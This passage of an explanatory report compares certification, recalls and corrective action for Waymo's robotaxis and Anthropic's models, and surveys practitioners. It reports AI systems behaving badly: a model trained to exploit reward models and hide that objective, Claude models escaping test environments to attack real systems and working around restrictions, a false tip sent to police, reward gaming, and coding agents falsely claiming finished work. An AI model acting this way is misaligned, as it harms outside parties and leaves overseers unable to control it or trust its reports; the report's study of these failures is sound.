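The main argument against relying on certification is that people read a certificate as a claim about behavior. Companies encourage this reading. When Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, it listed testing and monitoring to "verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements. IBM presents the certification of its Granite models as confirming that they align with "internationally recognized best practices for safe and responsible AI", and adds that the process took less than three months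 and ended with no nonconformities.

A result of no nonconformities means only that the auditor found no unmet requirement in the records and interviews, and the invoice company could have achieved the same result. A customer could easily take it to mean that an independent expert had tested these models and found them safe. Certification can also encourage a human form of specification gaming, if staff learn to produce the records that satisfy an auditor and spend less time looking for problems.

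### Which developers are certified

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on January 13, 2025, and described itself as one of the first frontier AI laboratories to obtain one. Schellman, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued it. The announcement came six months before ISO and IEC published the standard for certifiers.

A certificate applies only within its stated scope, which the company chooses. Salesforce's covers its AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. Anthropic's public statements are less clear about scope. Its announcement refers generally to the company's AI management system and directs readers to its Trust Center for the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records the certification without a scope. An Anthropic support article lists the certification for commercial products, such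 as Claude for Work and the API, and refers users of consumer products to a different article. None of the three sources states whether the certificate covers the training of new models.

Two websites that compare vendors disagree on whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. EFROS's *OpenAI ChatGPT* reports that it had none as of May 2026, while StackPosture listed one as verified on June 10. OpenAI may have obtained it in between, but neither website is a strong source. OpenAI itself has announced an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, but that certificate covers information security, not how the models behave.

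Since its certification, Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and it has accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to the training signal more than once. A certificate therefore does not rule out serious misbehavior or process failures. But these incidents are weak evidence against the standard, which does not require organizations to prevent every failure. The repeated exposure is more relevant, because corrective action is supposed to prevent a recurrence. If the certificate covers model training, an auditor would have good reason to ask what the company changed after the first exposure.

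Researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without certification to find out whether it reduces such failures. Counting disclosed incidents would not be enough, because a company that searches its records for misbehavior will probably find more of it than one that does not.

### The European standard for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act treats AI as a matter of product safety and puts its strictest demands on high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found ISO/IEC 42001 "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act". The brief explains that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organizations that use AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental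 rights from particular products. This criticism is slightly harsh, since ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess effects on people, though it largely leaves them to decide what to do about those effects.

European standards bodies responded with their own quality-management standard, known in draft as prEN 18286. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption as EN 18286:2026 to July 12, 2026, and its publication in the EU's Official Journal to October 14. Because of that publication, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal duties it covers. These are mainly the duties in Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first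 harmonized standard for the Act, with others to follow on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (October 2025 draft) takes a different approach. It defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, and the scope of a management system includes the set of AI systems it covers. Separate clauses cover verification and validation, changes to systems, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Validation includes checking that the requirements themselves are adequate for the intended purpose, which is the right check for a misgeneralized goal. For the invoice agent, it would mean asking whether "match the accountant's payment on past invoices" is an adequate requirement for an agent that should pay only for delivered goods.

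The European draft defines a requirement more narrowly than ISO/IEC does. ISO/IEC counts an expectation as a requirement if it is "generally implied", even if nobody wrote it down. A customer could argue that not paying for missing windows counts as a requirement under that definition. The European draft removes those words and recognizes only needs that are stated and obligatory, so an auditor would have to point to a particular rule.

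The European approach also leaves important choices to the provider. The JRC researchers accept that standards may not be able to set accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system, and expect the standards to define how providers should choose and justify their own. A hiring tool that had learned to favor the wrong applicants could still have complete documentation if its provider chose tests in which the applicants it favored happened to be the right ones. The Commission's request for standards does not cover the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, although it does cover high-risk systems that contain such a model.

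### Auditing the model itself

Technical auditors examine the model as well as the paperwork. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic, tested whether investigators could find an objective that other researchers had planted in a language model.

The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training, even where that made the answers worse for users. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about some 50 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

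Four teams that did not know the objective then had up to three days to investigate. The three teams that found it had access to the model's parameters and training data. Their methods included searching the data, trying to provoke revealing behavior, and using sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, much like an ordinary customer, and did not find the objective.

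Only one team was in that position, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck. It was also easier than many real audits would be, because planting the objective had left behind documents that discussed it and the teams were playing a game in which there was something to find. The teams investigated only one model, so the experiment does not show how often such teams would raise a false alarm about a harmless one.

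A misgeneralized goal may leave less evidence. The invoice agent's training data would contain no document about paying for undelivered goods, only 50,000 invoices, none of which involved a partial delivery. An investigator with the data could discover this by comparing the quantities ordered and delivered, but would have to think of doing so. A customer with access only to the agent would have to think of testing it with a partial delivery.

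A company can make such an investigation part of its management system, because ISO/IEC 42001 allows companies to add their own controls. The certifier could then check whether the investigators had the parameters and training data they asked for, and whether anyone acted on their findings before release.

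## Monitoring, recalls and corrective action after release

However well manufacturers test a product, some failures appear only in use. The company then has to notice them, find out why they happen and repair every copy. Manufacturers therefore depend on discoveries made after delivery. For example, the builder who paid for 100 windows and received 60 would soon find out, because someone on the site would count them.

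### The corrective-action loop

Quality engineers usually begin by containing the problem, for instance by halting deliveries or switching off a function. They then gather records, try to reproduce the failure and look for its cause. After changing the product, they check that the failure no longer occurs, look for the same weakness in related products and keep watching in case the failure returns. Under ISO 21448, companies should also keep watching automated driving functions in which nothing has broken.

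Ford's larger brake recall followed this routine closely. The cause was a dip in voltage, which engineers can reproduce repeatedly on a test bench, so they could compare the old and new software under the same conditions.

The corrective-action loop assumes that engineers can isolate a cause, remove it and show that it is gone. Learned components make all of this harder. There may be no error code, so someone has to recognize that competent-looking behavior is wrong. Several causes can produce the same behavior, and removing one leaves the others in place. Retraining can also change how the component handles situations unrelated to the failure. If the failure was rare, a few weeks without a recurrence are weak evidence that the fix worked.

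Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, has left an unusually detailed public record of such repairs. It owns its robotaxis, so it carries out a recall remotely, by sending the cars new software or changing where they may drive. It also files a report with the regulator NHTSA.

### School buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and students were getting off. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), the document that opened it, lists "Media Reports" as the prompt and counts this one incident. Waymo's cars were then driving about 2 million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar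 incidents had very likely happened before.

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes an event that the company found through its own field monitoring. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, also on September 22, and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, Waymo's engineers analyzed a rise in such events and identified a cause. On October 30, an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and all affected cars received the new software between November 5 and 17. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

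According to the filing, Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The problem began with a release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the path. The remedy changed the software's priorities so that a car stays where it is while the bus has its signals on, even if the car appears to be blocking someone.

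This failure most resembles emergent behavior from combined changes, one of the three failures peculiar to trained systems. Keeping out of a bus's way and using a new prediction method are each sensible, but together they made cars pass stopped school buses. A regression test with a stopped bus might have revealed the problem before the release, but it is unclear from the filing whether Waymo had run one. Returning to the previous release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would have removed the behavior without any diagnosis, but Waymo would also have lost every improvement since August.

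The violations continued. By late November, cameras on the Austin school district's buses in Texas had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars passing them illegally. In one case, a student was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, the district wrote to Waymo that five of the 19 happened after the company had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the correction, since the rollout took almost two weeks.

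On November 24 Tanya Topka, an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether it had stopped driving during student pickup and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo declined to suspend service. It believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. By late January the district had counted 23 violations, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

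### The same violation with a different cause

The NTSB, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, opened its own inquiry on January 23, 2026. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs a violation in Austin on January 12, eight weeks after Waymo finished updating its cars.

An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. While four other vehicles drove past the bus, the car sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance agents, who advise its cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed.

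Nothing in the description suggests that the car mistook itself for an obstacle. It stopped, waited and asked for help, and then a person gave it a wrong answer. This violation would have happened even if the November correction had worked perfectly. An engineer who looked only at the outcome, a Waymo car passing a bus, would count it as a failure of that correction.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers. Waymo's Safety Board had considered how often people pass school buses when it decided on the recall. If a robotaxi only has to do better than people, a repair can count as successful even if occasional violations continue. But a flaw in Waymo's software affects every car that runs it, while a careless driver endangers only the children at one stop. The law also doesn't excuse a violation because the driver is better than average.

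### Did the repair work?

In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate. Reuters reported that most of the incidents known to the regulator occurred after Waymo said it had updated every car (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026).

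According to NHTSA, most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix, but that doesn't settle whether the fix helped. The faulty behavior lasted about two months before the fix, and the query came almost a year after it. If Waymo cars had passed 10 school buses in those two months and 15 in the following 12, most of the incidents would have come after the fix even though the rate had fallen from five a month to just over one. The real numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA marks the total as confidential, and that opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

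A better measure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA requested the data needed to calculate this in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated December 3. Waymo had to state how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and explain how the company first learned of each incident and what caused it. NHTSA also asked what criteria remote assistants use to decide that a car may proceed.

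The 12 citations give a rough idea of how long a company has to wait for evidence. They fall within 51 days, which is about one every four days. If the correction had done nothing and the cars kept meeting buses as often as before, the chance of 14 days without a citation would have been

e^(−14 × 12/51) ≈ 4 percent.

Two weeks without an incident would therefore have been reasonable evidence that the correction had some effect. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level, Waymo would have needed about 128 incident-free days with school buses on the road. Its Safety Board decided on the recall 15 days after the rollout ended.

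Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. At the old rate, it would have received about 35 over five months of school, so the cars' behavior has probably improved a good deal, unless the authorities have become less willing to issue citations. Later changes may have contributed as much to the improvement as the correction of November 2025. Some violations also go uncited, since NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin, where the school district documented 19 violations.

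### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo took corrective action several times for a second problem, cars driving into construction zones. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

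According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars entered these zones because they gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. A car that recognizes a row of cones but drives between them to avoid something else has the wrong priorities, which is a different problem from lacking the ability to recognize the cones. Waymo addressed both with new software that improved recognition, ranked construction zones higher among the hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistants do more.

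| Waymo's response | In place by | Next known incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Operational measures after the Phoenix incidents | Between April 20 and May 18 | Seven cars on May 18 |
| New software and further operational measures | June 29 | Eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 |
| Software update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | November 6 | Three cars on November 9 |

The autumn incidents led Waymo to file another recall on November 19. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the filing's description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

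The day after the three cars entered closed lanes, another tried to get past police holding back traffic on a freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a final remedy.

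The second recall Waymo filed that day concerned intersections where a person directs traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had already fixed the problem when it filed the recall.

The June remedy may still have prevented many incidents. The first incident in the autumn recall came three months after the rollout ended, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many closed lanes its cars encountered and avoided in that time. But the remedy did not solve the problem, and the November 6 update visibly failed within days.

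### A flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving when and where they were likely to meet a flooded, faster road. It did not change how the cars react to water. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the filing for the resulting recall of 3,791 vehicles, describes these restrictions as an interim remedy. In May, while the final remedy was still in development, NHTSA reminded Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that it had to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

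Like an independent safety mechanism, a restriction of this kind works whatever caused the behavior. A car that stays in its depot during a storm can't drive into a flood, whether the fault lies in a rule, a map or a trained network. But the company loses rides, and the restriction depends on the forecast. It wouldn't stop a car from driving into water from a main that burst on a dry day.

### Rule, map or learned component?

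None of these cases is a proven example of goal misgeneralization. An automated car combines learned components with hand-written rules and maps, and recall filings seldom show which of these caused the problem. Waymo left the field for describing the cause blank in its filings on school buses, floods and the first set of construction zones, although it explained the school-bus problem elsewhere in that filing.

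The flooded road case looks most like a wrong goal, because the car detected the danger and drove on. But a programmer could have produced the same behavior by writing a rule to slow down for water and forgetting a rule to stop. In the school bus case, the instruction to keep out of the way sounds like a deliberate design decision, and the new prediction method may well have been a trained model, but the filing doesn't identify either as such. A car that drives past a ramp closure sign may have a detector that doesn't recognize the sign or a map that shows the ramp as open.

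An investigator would need the training data and the reward to establish goal misgeneralization. If Waymo had trained a component to make way for buses using only examples in which moving was the right choice, the component could have learned never to block a bus instead of learning to obey the bus's signals, as its developers intended. The filing is consistent with this explanation and several others.

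An engineer who changes a rule can read the new version and predict with some confidence what else the change will affect. Repairing a learned component requires new examples, retraining and rechecking situations it handled correctly before. The public can't tell which kind of repair Waymo made, so it can't judge how well the fix should work in new situations.

### Fewer crashes and repeated recalls

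However, in an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November. The analysis was not independent, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference over so many miles.

This is compatible with the recalls, because a count of injury crashes leaves out incidents without an injury, however dangerous they were. Waymo knew of no collisions from the school-bus behavior it recalled or from the closed lanes in the autumn. The statistics also end in June, before the incidents of October and November.

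Even a flaw that injured people could be hard to detect from the total number of injury crashes. Suppose human drivers would have caused 270 injury crashes over the same distance. With 82 percent fewer, Waymo would have had about 49. If a flaw in how its cars handled construction zones had caused five more, the total would have been 54, and Waymo could still have reported 80 percent fewer. Construction workers would have faced a serious new danger even though the average passenger and pedestrian remained much safer than with a human driver.

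Waymo notes in the school-bus filing that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the buses. The low injury rate in the crash record suggests that this protection is generally effective, so it probably limited the risk. It does not fully replace stopping, because a child can run out from in front of a bus too late for any car to brake.

Crashes also reach the regulator more reliably than other misbehavior. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation in response to a crash report that its standing order requires, according to the agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The regulator learned of the first school-bus case, in which nobody was hurt, from the media.

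### AI agents on real websites

AI agents can also misbehave where nobody is monitoring them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without some of their usual safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected.

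Anthropic did not notice the incidents at the time and went looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had overlooked evaluations in its monitoring, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the rest it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Its search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August.

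On October 9, Anthropic published another disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, whose system marked it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic had reviewed transcripts in August, but only from models it had not yet released, and it was looking for models that had escaped from their test environments or exploited mistakes in how these were set up. Haiku 4.5 had been released in 2025,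 so that review probably would not have covered the false tip.

A wider review covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*. People can't read that many, so another AI system has to select the suspicious ones. If it wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 100,000, staff would have about 4,800 false alarms to read. A stricter filter would reduce that number but would be more likely to miss a real incident.

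### Why the models did it

Anthropic's containment measures resemble Waymo's restrictions. It paused cybersecurity evaluations, moved the riskiest ones into better-isolated environments and built a program that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside partners to cut off internet access by default and to check this before every evaluation. It also asked them to tell the model what it must not do, because a statement such as "you have no internet access" may be wrong. After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

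A faulty connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. Anthropic suggested in August that the models may have explained away the evidence that the systems were real, and that they may have been reckless, meaning willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Researchers can test such an explanation more easily with a language model than with a car, because they can change part of a transcript and let the model continue from there. Anthropic reported in September that when it made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. Misreading the evidence therefore cannot be the whole cause, at least in that transcript, and correcting only the description of the test environment would leave part of the problem in place.

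Anthropic also looked for a cause in training, and suspected tasks that a model could pass by cheating, or only by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

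The comparison with the earlier version makes it likely that the training caused the behavior. It does not show that flawed environments caused the real incidents, because Anthropic trained this model much more heavily on them than it trains its products. The company calls the connection a hypothesis and expects other causes contributed.

If the hypothesis is right, Anthropic began the corrective action months before it discovered the incidents. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had started addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and piling up caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the software around them and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems. It also traced the accidental exposure of the model's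 written reasoning to several configuration errors and added technical safeguards against a repeat.

Some flawed environments remained in training after human reviewers dismissed automated monitors' warnings about them as false alarms. The remote assistant in Michigan made a similar mistake after the car had stopped and sent the right question.

### Who noticed first

| Case | Who noticed first | How long it took | Did the response hold? |
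|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Waymo's monitoring and, separately, the media | Less than a month until engineers were investigating | Violations continued, at an unknown rate |
| Waymo in construction zones, spring 2026 | Not stated; Waymo's safety committee was reviewing the events by April 20 | One to nine days | No, despite two rounds of changes |
| Waymo on a flooded road, April 2026 | Waymo | Same day | The restriction took effect at once; the final remedy was still in development in May |
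| Claude's access to outside systems, 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About seven months for the January incident | Too early to tell |
| Claude's false police tip, July 2026 | Anthropic | About two months, including the report to the police | Anthropic suspended live internet access |

Waymo usually noticed misbehavior within days or weeks, while Anthropic took months. A car's mistakes happen in front of drivers, police officers and bus cameras, and Waymo knows where each of its vehicles is. In Anthropic's case, the police website received what looked like ordinary spam, and nobody there had any reason to suspect an AI company. OpenAI took days to notice the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which had hundreds of millions of users who could complain.

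These times also cover only incidents that companies know about and have disclosed. If an agent's action left no trace that anyone searched for, it does not appear in any table, and the true average delay is longer than the average for these cases.

Waymo reacted to the Phoenix incidents within days but still had no final remedy for closed lanes seven months later. Restricting where its cars drove was more dependable than trying to change their behavior, because a car kept off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But companies intend such restrictions to be temporary. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25, once it considered the problem solved, and had to stop again in November.

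## What practitioners report

Waymo and Anthropic have left detailed public records of their failures, but most companies have not. So researchers have asked engineers, testers and managers how they work and what goes wrong. Their answers describe everyday practice better than a recall filing does, but people can report only failures they have noticed.

### Safety engineers, 2017 to 2023

The Swedish research project SMILE held six workshops with vehicle makers and engineering firms about neural networks that help a vehicle perceive its surroundings. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Safely Entering the Deep* that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of such networks. For example, participants could not settle whether a wrong classification counts as a hardware failure, or what complete test coverage means for a network. They often used "robustness" to mean simply "something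 you can trust".

In July and August 2017, the project also surveyed 49 practitioners. Twenty worked mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace, and none considered themselves an expert in machine learning. Twenty-nine agreed that their organizations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate machine learning, and only ten thought their organizations were well prepared.

The respondents rated seven challenges, and 29 respondents called robustness extremely important. The list also included deliberate attacks, the huge number of possible inputs and the difficulty of writing requirements, but not wrong learned goals or gamed rewards. Borg and colleagues had planned to sort the research literature with a scheme from Google Brain that included reward hacking. They dropped it because it did not cover the papers they had found, and derived their own categories from those papers.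 The practitioners therefore rated the problems that verification researchers were writing about at the time. They could add other challenges in a free-text answer, and the published examples include uncertain sensor data and regulators' lack of knowledge.

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on critical systems with machine learning, including a functional safety manager, a requirements engineer and two academic researchers. Six described a lack of requirements for how varied the training data must be or when a dataset is complete. One recalled an agreement to collect data in varying weather and asked what varying weather meant. Five said the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing trained models.

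The gaps these engineers described can also leave a wrong goal undetected. But their examples were darkness, rain and snow, which reduce visibility, rather than changes in how other cars behave.

The interviewees also had doubts about monitors. Four could see only a model's inputs and outputs, in one case because a supplier would not reveal the details. One complained that a monitor lowers the rate of correct detections, as the safety cage did in SMIRK. Another objected to moving responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, and thought safety should come from both together.

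For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They introduced two methods, failure mode and effects analysis and system-theoretic process analysis, and asked for first reactions. The interviewees thought both methods could give their work useful structure but expected difficulty fitting them into a fast-moving industry. Only two of the 30 were engineers. Because the study collected impressions of the methods rather than results from using them, it cannot show whether an analysis of interactions would have revealed any emergent behavior.

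### Carmakers in 2025 and 2026

More recent interviews suggest that carmakers have trouble keeping their requirements up to date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers in automotive perception, mostly in Sweden, between March and June 2025. Teams retrain models and replace sensors faster than they revise documents and repeat tests. Saeeda and Abraham call one result "semantic drift", where the documented requirements no longer match what the system has learned to do. Another is a validation backlog, because software updates arrive faster than the company can recertify them.

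Semantic drift could include goal misgeneralization or emergent behavior from successive updates. However, the usual remedy is to update the document to match the system. This is right if the system has gained a useful ability that nobody documented. But if a lane-keeping system has started to follow other cars, the document is correct and the engineers need to change the system.

*Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten practitioners from two teams at one carmaker. Data leakage occurs when the same or very similar images end up in both the training data and the test data, so a model can score well by recognizing images it has already seen. Machine-learning engineers saw leakage as a mistake in dividing the data, while design and verification engineers thought more about whether the data represented the right situations. The teams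 relied on experience to prevent leakage and usually detected it when performance looked odd, rather than with a dedicated tool.

A system that has learned the wrong goal may show no such oddity. Keeping training and test levels completely separate would not have exposed the CoinRun agent's wrong goal, for example, and engineers who checked only for duplicate images would have found nothing wrong. The design and verification engineers' question about representative situations is more useful, but only if someone thinks of the relevant situation.

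Other recent studies also focus on data. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, nine of them in automotive and safety-critical AI. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) reports a survey of 185 people in the EU who work with data in machine-learning teams. Better data can reduce goal misgeneralization, but it does not correct a reward that favors the wrong behavior.

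### Developers who build on other companies' models

Many software developers adapt an existing model for their product instead of training one from scratch. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 such developers, a survey of 86 practitioners and a classification of 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. Only two of the 16 interviewees worked on safety-critical systems.

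The interviewers asked developers an open-ended question about "AI safety". Developers took the term to mean problems in their own products, such as hallucinations, privacy leaks, bias and unreliable output. Thirteen of the 16 raised harmful, biased or inappropriate output, eight raised privacy and eight raised reliability. When someone brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence, the interviewers steered the conversation back to concrete technical failures. This was reasonable for a study of everyday development, but it may have cut short remarks about systems with goals of their own.

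The survey then asked respondents to rate the importance of the problems that had come up in the interviews. Each problem averaged between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5, but respondents could not rate problems that were not on the list. The classification of incidents had the same limitation. Gao and colleagues assigned 50.3 percent of the incidents to "reliability and robustness", which included automated cars running red lights. This category does not distinguish between a car that failed to detect the light and one that had learned to follow the traffic.

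The developers took most of their precautions late in the process. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described testing for failures, but only five described studying the information available about a model, and only three described examining the contents of datasets. Someone who adapts a purchased model often cannot access its original training data, and so has little chance of finding out what behavior its training rewarded.

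Finding a failure does not always lead to corrective action. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews conducted between February and May 2025 with 19 practitioners who worked on products that use language models. Many relied on "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and judges whether the answers seem right. Teams also collected more formal results but often could not use them to make improvements, because they could not tell whether the prompt, the search for relevant documents or the model itself had caused a failure.

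Large companies have similar problems. Nahar and colleagues studied Microsoft through 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. According to a summary by van der Maden and colleagues, manual testing took up 76.6 percent of the testing effort, and only 36.3 percent of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms. Van der Maden and colleagues do not regard informal checks as a sign of bad work, since many qualities of a conversation are hard to measure.

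Companies that use agents seem to prefer changing the system around the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study with 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, found that they achieve reliability mainly through the design of the whole system rather than better algorithms. This approach resembles the use of independent safety mechanisms in functional safety.

Less is known about the staff who manage AI governance. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) is an action-research study, a type in which researchers both observe an organization and try out a change in it. It describes ISO/IEC 42001 as providing structure for an organization but finds a gap between such resources and the work of individual teams. Small organizations may also struggle to evaluate the available guides. That diagnosis comes from a review of existing resources, which does not measure how many companies have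 the problem.

### Developers who supervise coding agents

Among practitioners' complaints, those about coding agents most closely resemble specification gaming. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Forty-one percent said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39 percent said that they often received plausible but incorrect output. The most common reason for stepping in, cited by 65 percent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction.

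A false claim of completion may result from an honest mistake, a lack of ability or an attempt to satisfy a check without doing the work. The survey answers do not distinguish between these causes. Someone would have to examine what the agent did to tell them apart, and only 20 percent of the developers said they logged or audited agents' actions. An agent that deletes a test leaves a trace in the changed code, which 56 percent said they inspected. But if an agent looks up the expected answers and copies them into its program, the code alone may not show where they came from.

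Fifty-three percent of developers in the survey also let agents work with high autonomy on testing, more than for any of the other ten activities. This is a concern because an agent that writes both a program and its tests can make the two agree even if both are wrong.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions, such as running commands or reading secret files. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. That difference could easily be chance. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other respondents did.

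These habits are not necessarily careless. Wu and colleagues point out that quick approval can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. They also cite Anthropic's usage records, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), an earlier study, is more reassuring. It drew on observations of 13 developers at work and a survey of 99, and concluded that experienced developers check everything an agent produces. Developers can check the product while paying less attention to the actions that led to it.

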